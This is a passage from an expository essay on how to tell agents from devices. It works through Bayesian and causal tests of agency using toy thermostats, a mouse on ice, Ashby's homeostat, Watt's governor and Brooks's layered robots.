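| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85 (about 944) times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or about 99.9 per cent. For running in circles, the odds favour the device by more than 200 million to one.

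Inefficient behaviour can still count as agency. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to get to, and a simple reaction to the square ahead would not explain how the triangle reached it. In a further test, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device description fitted this path better, scoring 64.49 against 92.14 for the agent description, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent description include occasional changes of goal, its score for the same path fell to 30.30, well below the device description's.

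The method assumes that every system is either a device or an agent as defined, so it can favour one description even when both are poor. On the random path, it gives the device description a probability of 92 per cent, but guessing each of the 100 moves at one chance in four would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either description. The 92 per cent therefore does not mean that the triangle behaves much like a device.

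### The thermostat and the Go network

*Agents and Devices* takes up Dennett's remark that the thermostat is the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and argues that it is a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. We can describe it as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the set value, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to that value. For a falling stone, the physical description is simpler. Newton's laws give its path directly, whereas if we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola.

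A similar calculation shows that a small change can decide which description fits the toy thermostat better. Suppose an observer watches it for five full cycles, or 20 steps. In the device description, the heater setting depends on the previous setting and the latest reading. Four combinations of these occur in each cycle, so the observer sees each combination five times, always with the same result. If the observer starts with no idea how likely heating is for a given combination, its five observed results have a probability of 1/6. The device description therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of (1/6)⁴, or 1/1,296.

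Suppose the thermostat is an agent whose goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. In ten of the twenty steps, the room starts at 19 or 21, and only one heater setting will keep it in range. If every rate of error is equally likely beforehand, the chance of ten correct choices in a row is 1/11. In the other ten steps, the room starts at 20 and either setting will keep it in range, so the goal gives each setting a probability of 1/2. The agent description therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/11 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/11,264, so the thermostat has about a 10 per cent chance of being an agent.

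But suppose the goal is to keep the room in that range while switching the heater as seldom as possible. Then only one setting is best at each step, the agent description gives the sequence a probability of 1/21, and the chance that the thermostat is an agent rises to 98 per cent. This goal takes longer to state, which is a reason to give it a lower prior weight. If that weight were about 60 times lower than the device description's, the two descriptions would end up equally likely.

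A system can be purely reactive and still clearly count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network turns a board position into a move, and it plays well even without the program's search through possible continuations. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and lets us predict a great deal. The network would presumably also meet Bennett's unity condition, since the positions in which it plays a given kind of move may have little in common except that the move helps it win.

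Unlike some other verdicts, this one doesn't depend on internal structure. The network can move without comparing possible futures, so it may lack the planning mechanism in Dovetail's five-part account of agents. The calculation also doesn't depend on how a system stores its rule. The toy thermostat and the lookup table with five billion rows get the same probability for their first 20 steps because they behave identically.

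### Priors and lists of goals

Orseau and colleagues describe the probability in *Agents and Devices* as subjective, since it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They discuss several priors, including Solomonoff's, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. They note that with this prior, an observer's initial bias among device descriptions soon matters little as evidence accumulates.

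Solomonoff's prior makes it harder to tell agents from devices, though. A general planning program is itself a program, so the class of devices includes one that takes any goal and works out the best actions. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, enough to specify the planner, however complicated the behaviour becomes. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long running times, which greatly weakens this result. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, so that a goal of length ℓ has a weight of 2^−2ℓ. They offer this as one possible adjustment, and a different one could change whether close cases like the thermostat count as agents.

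The list of candidate goals matters just as much. Orseau and colleagues call their four goals a very small set. They remark that the wall-following triangle seems to lose its agency once we notice its simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", though one might be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, however, so the score of 45.55 shows only that the triangle was poor at seeking balloons. The rule might still have described the triangle better than a goal about walls, but the experiment did not test this.

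### Short behaviours and lucky rocks

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to judging agency by how much a goal compresses behaviour. The first concerns systems that can do very little. If a system makes a single choice between two options, one bit describes its behaviour completely, and no statement of a goal can be shorter. The toy thermostat has a similar problem. Its six-entry table can be filled in only 2⁶, or 64, ways, so six bits are enough to specify it. Only an unusual language could express "keep the room near 20 degrees" in fewer.

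Their second objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so the method might wrongly classify it as an agent.

A defender could reply that the rock is also easy to describe as a device, because it stays where it is. If staying put is the only thing it can do, both descriptions predict this with certainty, and the probability of agency stays at one half, where it started. The same is true of the doorstop. The objection is stronger if the pipe is irregular and the rock happens to match every bump. A physical description of the rock's surface would be long, while "it fills the pipe" is short for anyone who already knows the pipe's shape. If the surface counts as the rock's output, the goal compresses it very well, even though the rock fits by luck.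 Kenton and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, a test the rock fails.

### Later formal versions

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, dropped the comparison of probabilities and asked when one can consistently interpret a machine as solving a decision problem. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, rewards depend on a hidden state that the solver learns about only through observations. An interpretation assigns each state of the machine a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. These beliefs must change with each observation according to Bayes' rule, and the machine's actions must be the best ones given its beliefs. An agent is then a system together with such an interpretation.

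The toy thermostat has such an interpretation. Suppose the hidden state is whether the room is due for heating, and the thermostat is rewarded for heating when heating is due and for not heating when it isn't. We interpret ON as certainty that heating is due and OFF as certainty that it is not. In the imagined world, a cold reading comes only when heating is due, a hot reading comes only when it is not, and a middle reading means that nothing has changed. The six entries of the table are then the updates that Bayes' rule requires, and the heater setting is always the best one.

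Such interpretations are easy to find, however. If every action earns the same reward, every action is the best one, and the doorstop solves its problem perfectly. In *Formalising the Intentional Stance 1*, McGregor, Virgo and a co-author (2024) attributed combined states of belief and desire to stochastic processes, meaning systems whose outputs may be partly random, and proved that every such system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. Such a description can specify a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic, as both the toy thermostat and the doorstop are. The existence of an interpretation therefore cannot show that something is an agent, and a test based on the intentional stance also needs a way to judge which interpretations are better.

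*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes scoring a system by how much a utility function helps predict its actions. The candidate predictors are agents that pursue that function with varying reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the system's actions than uniform guessing does. Because the baseline is guessing, having a simple mechanism does not lower a system's score the way it does in *Agents and Devices*.

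The toy thermostat chooses between two heater settings, so perfect prediction scores one bit per step. If its utility depends only on keeping the room between 19 and 21 degrees, it scores two bits per four-step cycle, because its choices at 20 degrees remain unpredictable. If its utility also depends on switching the heater rarely, it can score all four bits. The doorstop has only one possible action, so no utility function can improve the prediction, and it scores zero.

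## Would the machine act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The rock that fits a pipe by luck fails this test. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The definition draws on Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, and the firm's reason for choosing its price is the profit it expects.

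Applying this definition takes experiments, or at least thought experiments. Kagan and colleagues use a different condition for agency, but they agree that watching a system's behaviour is not enough, because outside circumstances may prevent the system from doing what it otherwise could.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues describe a situation as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the toy thermostat's room, the mechanism for temperature is the rule that it rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The mechanism for a decision is the system's policy, the rule by which it decides.

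An experimenter can interfere with either kind of variable. Opening a window for a minute changes the temperature but not how the heater affects it. Replacing the heater with a cooling unit changes the mechanism. The test in the definition is whether changing the mechanism through which actions take effect changes the policy.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

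going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

going left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30.

In each line, the first product is the chance that the mouse keeps its footing and finds the cheese, and the second is the chance that it slips and finds the cheese anyway. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two totals swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. Making the ice more slippery instead can have the same effect. If the mouse keeps its footing only a quarter of the time, its best plan is to set off to the left, because it will probably slip to the right.

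Some changes don't change the best choice. If the chance of keeping its footing falls only to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.58, so a mouse that behaves as before has not failed the test. The experimenter has to choose changes that make a different policy best.

Two further checks show what the mouse wants. First, suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Second, if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, its rule should stop responding to where the cheese is, because no choice is better than another. This second check separates a decision from something that merely changes along with its surroundings.

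### The reversed heater

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent.

If the toy thermostat is wired to an air conditioner and starts in state ON at 19 degrees, it stays in ON and cools the room without limit. Swapping the "cold" and "hot" columns in its table would keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, but the device cannot swap them itself.

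In the new room, the thermostat's heater runs continuously instead of half the time. But the thermostat's six entries are the same as before, and the definition requires a change of policy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition for AI systems and adds that the change must maintain or improve the system's performance. It divides the definition into three conditions. The system must act towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. According to the paper, the thermostat meets the first condition in a simple form but neither of the others, because its only "model" of heating is implicit in its design.

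*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback and revision because it senses the effect of its own switching. In the reversed room, it senses that effect at every step but revises nothing. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a similar example, in which a thermostat's thermometer gets stuck at 67 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat keeps running the heater even though the reading does not rise.

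The governor fails in the same way. If somebody reversed its linkage so that the rising weights opened the steam valve, the engine would run faster and faster. The doorstop has only one possible action, so it has no other policy to adopt.

### Does the thermostat inherit agency from its designer?

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the device differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy will generally not change if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an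 agent even though the finished policy usually is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Kenton and colleagues replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". They also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant that fights to save its queen probably would not.

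The word "inherits" misleadingly suggests that the thermostat itself now passes the test. On its own it still fails, because the designer is the one who would have done something different. The same reasoning applies to much simpler objects. A carpenter would have cut a doorstop differently for a heavier door, so the doorstop together with the carpenter passes. Even the rock in the pipe passes if a plumber picked it out of a heap because it fitted. Including the creation process therefore cannot show that a thermostat has a better claim to agency than a doorstop.

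Another commenter found it counterintuitive to treat a system together with its creation process as an agent, since most people think of agents as physical things. The larger system also adapts only in the sense that a different past would have produced a different thermostat. If somebody reverses the heater tomorrow and the designer is no longer there to change the thermostat, the room will keep getting colder.

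The designer does, however, explain why the thermostat's table suits an ordinary heater, whereas the rock may fit its pipe by chance. This matters for predicting what a device will do, because a frozen policy can still pursue a goal effectively in the conditions its makers prepared it for. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' follow-up to the paper, *Agency from a causal perspective*, interprets agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. A thermostat arguably does this as long as its heater works normally.

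Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on whether the model includes the designer's blueprint. The blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer a decision, because people who used a different temperature scale would have built a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But it means that an object labelled a "decision" may not decide anything itself.

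### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat can adapt after its designer has finished building it. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine with four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, which turns their magnets. The direction and strength of the currents determine whether the magnets settle in the centre or swing away from it.

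Each unit has a stepping switch whose 25 positions set how incoming current affects its magnet. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. The four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch steps from position to position until the magnet comes back.

In one experiment, Ashby connected two units so that each affected the other. The stepping switch in unit 1 controlled how that unit responded to unit 2, and Ashby controlled the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand. At first the pair was stable, and when he pushed magnet 2 one way, magnet 1 moved the same way. He then reversed the connection he controlled. The magnets swung past their limits, the switch in unit 1 stepped to a new position, and the pair settled down. Now the same push to magnet 2 made magnet 1 move the opposite way. When Ashby reversed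 the connection again, the switch had to step three times before the pair was stable.

If we treat unit 1 as the controller and unit 2 as the plant, this is very close to the mouse experiment. Ashby changed what unit 1's output did to unit 2, and unit 1 changed how it responded to unit 2. He contrasted the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected backwards to an aeroplane's ailerons, the flaps that make it roll. The automatic pilot would keep making any roll worse "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would do so only until the tilt was large enough to start its switches stepping.

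The homeostat also coped with a change Ashby had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and it stepped to new settings that made it stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. Ashby designed the search method, but he can't have chosen these settings in advance to suit the fibre.

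The homeostat seems to pass the informal version of the test. It can't work out which setting will help and tries one after another, but Kenton and colleagues also allow the mouse to learn from repeated trials. The search can be slow. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot containing a homeostat and found that adding units made the search take longer.

The formal version is harder to pass because its guarantee of a correct result assumes that agents always adopt the best available policy. The homeostat keeps the first setting that holds its magnets within their limits. If a change in its connections made a much better setting available without disturbing the magnets, it would keep the old one, while a mouse that knew of a better option would switch to it.

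Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* notes that one may interpret the values the machine maintains as its goal. But Ashby chose those values, and some writers require an agent to produce its own goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that accounts like Ashby's, which identify agency with adaptive self-stabilisation, are too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. This objection has less force against the test of whether a machine would act differently if its actions had different effects, because the thermostat fails that test despite its stability.

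### A thermostat that reverses itself

A much simpler machine than the homeostat can also recover from a reversed heater. Suppose we give the toy thermostat a thermometer that shows the exact temperature, a memory of the previous reading, and a connection to the heater that it can cross. With the connection crossed, state ON turns the heater off and state OFF turns it on. One extra rule reverses the connection whenever the room gets colder in state ON or warmer in state OFF. In the room where the heater cools, this happens:

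| Step | State | Connection | Heater | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ON | straight | on | 19 → 18 |
| 2 | ON | crossed | off | 18 → 19 |
| 3 | ON | crossed | off | 19 → 20 |
| 4 | ON | crossed | off | 20 → 21 |
| 5 | OFF | crossed | on | 21 → 20 |
| 6 | OFF | crossed | on | 20 → 19 |

Steps 3 to 6 then repeat, so after a single mistake the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees. The device used to turn the heater on when the room was cold and now turns it off, and it changed because its actions had different effects.

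However, the extra rule responds to a draught as it would to a reversed heater. Suppose the heater works normally but an open window takes two extra degrees per step from the room. The room then loses one degree per step with the heater on and three with it off. The original toy thermostat would leave the heater on. The modified one reverses its connection at every step because the room keeps cooling in state ON, so its heater runs only every other step and the room cools twice as fast on average.

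The device also fails the second check we used on the mouse, if we apply it strictly. With the heater disconnected, the device still reverses its connection whenever the room cools in state ON, although this no longer makes any difference, so the procedure would not label its heater setting as a decision. But a real mouse might also keep changing direction when nothing it did had any effect. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents never switch policies without a reason, which may be too strict for real animals.

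### What counts as the policy?

Whether the modified thermostat passes also depends on what we call its policy. A similar choice arose with the thermostat that swapped between two tables, which we could describe as changing either its rule or its state. If the modified thermostat's policy is the rule that currently links its state to the heater, crossing the connection changes that policy and the device passes. If the policy covers every history of inputs, it never changes and the device fails.

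The definition can't use the full sense, because then a mouse that learns would fail too. A function that gives the mouse's choice after every possible series of trials stays the same when the cheese moves.

Ashby noticed the same ambiguity in his own machine, the homeostat. The behaviour of its four magnets changes pattern when a switch steps, but the magnets and the four switches together form a system of eight variables that follows one permanent pattern. Described this way, he wrote, the homeostat and an ordinary stable system show "no essential difference". In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) relates the ambiguity to time scales. We can regard such a system as one complex regulator that copes with both frequent small disturbances and occasional large changes, or as a simpler regulator that copes with the small disturbances and reorganises itself after the large changes. In the second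 case, we can say that it has learned.

Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to separate the mouse's policy from what changes it. The experimenter puts the mouse back in the middle square for each trial. The policy is the rule the mouse follows within one trial, and it can change between trials as the mouse learns. A critic in the online discussion objected that mechanisms and ordinary variables have no clear boundary between them, and that people can change their policy in response to a single event. Kenton and colleagues accept that their formalism relies on such a division, but they consider the one that comes from repeated trials natural.

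A thermostat's operation does not divide naturally into trials. If we count each step as a trial, the modified thermostat carries its crossed connection from one trial to the next, so its policy adapts. If instead a trial lasts a day and the connection resets to straight every midnight, the device makes the same mistake every morning and corrects it in the same way, so its policy for the day never changes.

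Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on chosen variables, and Abel and colleagues, who share an author with them (Jonathan Richens), cite it to support their view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference. Abel and colleagues also quote the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. This makes it hard to say without qualification that a device adapts. But however we describe the two thermostats, only one can keep a room near 20 degrees with a reversed heater.

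Miehling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation. In *contextual* adaptation, a system changes its behaviour to suit its circumstances without changing its internal parameters, as a language model does during a conversation. In *parametric* adaptation, the rule itself changes, as when a robotic hand adjusts its policy because a gripper has become less responsive. *Reflective* adaptation, which they attribute to humans, includes abandoning one strategy for another. The modified thermostat's adaptation is parametric if its connection counts as a parameter and contextual if it does not. Either kind is enough for some degree of agency on their scale, so a policy with fixed parameters can also qualify if it responds suitably to context.

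### Informing the machine

A mouse that cannot know the cheese has moved will keep going right, but this shows only its ignorance. Kenton and colleagues therefore require the experimenter to make each change in a way that the system's policy can respond to. This is easy with people, because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

The toy thermostat is hard to defend on the same grounds, even though nobody has told it that the heater is reversed, because its sensor readings cannot change its table. As the room drops from 19 degrees to 10 and then to zero, the sensor only gives one cold reading after another. A technician could "inform" the thermostat only by exchanging two columns of the table, and then the technician would have adapted, not the thermostat. A condition that the thermostat would adapt if it were aware of the change is hard to apply, because a thermostat that could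 be aware of the change would be a different machine.

Retraining a frozen policy raises the same problem. It could count as giving the policy information about a changed world or as replacing it with another policy. Kenton and colleagues take the second view when they attribute agency to the training process. An internal change can't by itself show that one system has replaced another, since learning presumably changes a mouse's brain too. The difference between learning and replacement seems to be whether the system includes the process that turns evidence into a new rule. Ashby's homeostat contains the switches that change its settings, whereas the toy thermostat's table changes only if somebody rewrites it.

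## Does control need a separate processing stage?

On each turn, the toy thermostat sets the heater, takes a reading and then looks up its next state in its table. People often describe all control this way, as a cycle of sensing, processing and acting, and some accounts of agency locate the agent in the processing stage. Dovetail's five-part structure, for example, places planning or search between an agent's input and its output. If some good controllers have no separate processing stage, these accounts either exclude them or locate agency in the wrong part of the cycle.

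A middle stage could be distinct in any of three ways:

- It could be a separable part, which somebody could test or replace without disturbing the sensor or the actuator.
- It could have intermediate states, such as a stored number, that depend on what the device senses and affect what it does.
- It could be a step in a sequence, starting after the sensing has finished and ending before the action begins.

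A control system can have distinct functions without performing them in separate stages. *The difference between causes and mechanisms of behavior* (Powers, 2011) describes a control system as a network of functions that all operate at the same time, each continuously turning its inputs into an output.

Engineers have a good reason to build controllers with a middle stage. For a linear plant with random (Gaussian) noise and a penalty that grows with the square of the error, they can design the two halves of the best possible controller independently. One half estimates the plant's state from noisy readings, and the other turns the estimate into an output. This result, the *separation principle*, shows that a controller with a middle stage can be as good as any other for such plants, but not that every controller needs one.

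### Two ways to govern a steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the centrifugal governor to argue against a middle stage in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His target was the view that thinking is computation. An engine that drives several looms has to run at a steady speed, although the steam pressure varies and the load changes whenever somebody connects or disconnects a loom. Van Gelder imagined a computational governor that solves this problem in steps:

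1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two match, return to step 1. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the throttle valve.
4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

This device has a middle stage in all three senses. Van Gelder called it "homuncular" because it resembles a team of little workers who each do one job and pass on the result. He thought this feature normally comes with three others (representation, computation, and operation in a repeating sequence) and argued that Watt's governor has none of the four.

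In Watt's design, the flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, w the rate at which the arms rotate, l their length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The angle obeys

θ″ = w² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, θ″ is its acceleration, and r measures friction. The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third slows the arms so that they can settle. Once they have settled at an angle, θ′ and θ″ are zero, and the equation reduces to

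cos θ = g / (l × w²).

With arms 0.3 metres long and a rotation rate of 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.81 / (0.3 × 49), or 0.667, so the arms settle at about 48 degrees. At 7.7 radians per second, ten per cent faster, they settle at about 56.5 degrees, the balls are 3.5 centimetres higher, and the linkage has partly closed the valve. Below about 5.7 radians per second, the formula would require a cosine greater than 1, so the arms hang straight down.

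The valve affects the engine in turn. If we ignore the gearing, so that the arms rotate at the engine's speed, a simple equation for the engine is

I × w′ = k cos θ − L,

where I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, L is the load, and k cos θ is the turning force from the steam, which falls as the arms rise. The speed therefore affects the angle while the angle affects the speed. The arms are already closing the valve as they rise, and this slows the rotation that is lifting them. At no point does the governor finish measuring and begin adjusting.

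### Does the arm angle stand in for the speed?

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the governor does contain a representation. He and van Gelder agree that a representation stands in for something so that a system can respond appropriately to that thing. On Bechtel's analysis, this takes three things, all present in the governor: what is represented (the flywheel's speed), a state that carries information about it (the arm angle), and a user of that information (the valve). Watt added the arms to turn the flywheel's speed into a position, because speed cannot move a valve directly.

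Van Gelder had anticipated the claim that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, and he offered four arguments against it. One was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the word does not matter, because van Gelder's own explanation describes how the arms rise with the engine's speed and so close the valve. Another was that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the angle does represent speed because the valve also uses it.

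Van Gelder then denied that arm angle and engine speed are even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine except when both are steady. Suppose somebody disconnects a loom and the engine quickly speeds up from 7 to 7.7 radians per second. As the arms pass 52 degrees, their angle fits a steady speed of about 7.3, yet the linkage is already moving the valve. Bechtel sees the angle as a slightly outdated representation of the speed. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a state can represent something without ever correlating with it. On this view, a radiation alarm that has only given false alarms still represents leaks, because its function is to detect them.

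Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict between this relationship and representation, because one thing can stand in for another while also affecting it. The toy thermostat supports Bechtel's view, since its readings affect the temperature it measures.

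Bechtel's conditions are easy to meet, however. The tension in a bicycle's brake cable carries information about how hard the rider is squeezing the lever. The brake responds to that tension, and a designer put the cable there for this purpose. The cable therefore seems to represent the squeeze. Bechtel could accept this, since he calls the governor's representation "very low-level" and leaves open whether planning requires a higher kind. But if a brake cable has representations, having them is little evidence that a device processes anything.

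The philosopher Anthony Chemero raised the related question of what talk of representation adds once we have the equations. Weinberger's *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) points out that little changes if we treat the arms as settling instantly. We can then replace cos θ with g/(l × w²) in the engine's equation, which removes the angle. This is a weak argument against a middle state, though, because the equation is still true only if the arms are there, and a similar substitution would remove a fast digital thermometer's reading from the equations for a heated room.

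*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people are uneasy about calling the governor representational mainly because its parts act on one another by force. The arms push the linkage, and the linkage pushes the valve, whereas we expect a representation to be more like a message. Engineers sometimes separated signalling from pushing. The flyballs were too weak to move the gates of large water turbines, so the governor controlled a powered booster that moved them. The arms still moved exactly as before, but they only had to signal the speed.

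Bechtel also argues that a system without sequential steps can still have distinct parts, an issue he returns to in *Dynamics and Decomposition*. In fermentation, some reactions produce molecules that others consume, so the process is full of loops, yet biochemists can still identify the separate reactions and the enzymes that catalyze them. The governor's parts also work on different principles. Steam pressure turns the flywheel, rotation lifts the arms, and a linkage moves the valve.

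Computers can also have some of van Gelder's four features without the others. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that the debate relies too heavily on intuitions about simple systems like the governor. He offers a better comparison in the MONIAC, a hydraulic computer in which flows of water stood for flows of money through an economy. It represented and computed, but its flows all influenced one another at the same time. The governor's lack of sequential steps therefore does not show that it isn't computing.

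### The governor as a perceiver

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that one can describe even the governor as perceiving and then acting. They used *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism reduces the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input, either by changing its estimates or by changing the world. In their description, the governor observes its own arm angle and assumes that

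θ = x + z and x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + v,

where x is a hidden state of the engine, z and v are random errors, θ₀ is the angle that suits the present load, and α is how strongly x returns to θ₀. Perception adjusts the governor's estimate of x, and action changes the angle to bring it closer to the estimate.

Baltieri and colleagues then make α very large. The estimate goes almost immediately to θ₀ and stays there, which leaves only the equation for action:

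rate of change of action = −(a positive constant) × (θ − θ₀).

With suitable constants, this is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes when the arms are slightly away from their resting angle.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Baltieri and colleagues choose the constants to produce it. The perceptual half of the description also has almost no role once the estimate is fixed at θ₀. They call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, since terms such as the random errors express an observer's uncertainty, and they do not claim to have discovered a hidden stage there. Similarly, Coulomb's law gives the force between two electrons without implying that either calculates its distance from the other. They even note that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

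*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) similarly holds that the governor is at most a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, and does not have one that it uses. It proposes that a claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to new predictions that somebody can test. The active inference description of the governor reproduces an equation that engineers already had, so it does not pass that test. (Some theorems appear to show that every good regulator must have a model, which is a separate issue.)

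### What the governor holds steady

Weinberger argues that an engine with a governor settles at a lower speed under a heavier load, contrary to the textbook account that the governor keeps the speed constant as the load varies. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. This follows because the same arms both sense the engine's speed and move the valve.

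The two equilibrium conditions show the size of the effect. Setting k cos θ equal to L and combining this with the formula for the angle gives

w² = gk / (lL),

so the speed varies with one over the square root of the load. In this simple model, the engine settles at 7.7 radians per second instead of 7 if the load falls by about 17 per cent. Weinberger accepts that the dependence is weak enough for the textbook account to be roughly right. He thinks it is more accurate, though, to say that the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand for it.

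The order of cause and effect also depends on the timescale. From moment to moment, the engine's speed changes the arm angle, the angle changes the steam supply, and the steam changes the speed, which fits the familiar order of sensing before acting. Over a longer period, the load determines how much steam the engine needs, and the steam supply determines where the angle and speed settle. Weinberger compares this to a bath with the tap running. Widening the drain makes water leave faster at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow, so in the long run only the tap determines the outflow.

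Some tasks do need something extra between sensing and acting. A car's cruise control has to return to the same speed on a hill as on a flat road. If its engine power depended only on the present error, the extra power for the hill would disappear as soon as the error did. The controller therefore adds up its past errors:

power = k × (present error) + kᵢ × (sum of past errors).

The sum of errors over time can stay large after the present error has gone, and it keeps the car at the chosen speed. Weinberger concludes that such a controller must keep track of its set point internally, while nothing inside Watt's governor corresponds to a desired speed.

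This is a good argument that such a controller needs an intermediate state, but it does not show that the state must belong to a separate step. Weinberger dates controllers that can hold a quantity constant to the 1920s, but James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) describes machines in which a mechanism keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high and reducing it while the speed is too low. The sum of past errors is then how far the mechanism has moved, and it accumulates while the machine runs.

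### Robots without a central planner

A governor controls only one variable, so it may not show that machines with more to do can work without a middle stage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to build such machines without one. Earlier robots such as Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, used camera images to build a description of a room, planned a series of moves and then carried them out. Brooks called this approach "sense-model-plan-act" and thought it made robots slow and easily confused by changes in their surroundings.

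His alternative, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), divides a robot's controller by task. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Each layer connects sensors to motors, so the robot can operate before anybody builds the next layer. A layer consists of small finite-state machines that have a few timers and storage registers and send simple messages along fixed wires. A higher layer can, for a set time, replace messages entering a lower layer's machine or block messages leaving it.

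Suppose such a robot is heading down a corridor and meets a box. The lowest layer turns it away from the box, and the third layer then corrects its heading. The robot gets past without any part of it representing a route around the box.

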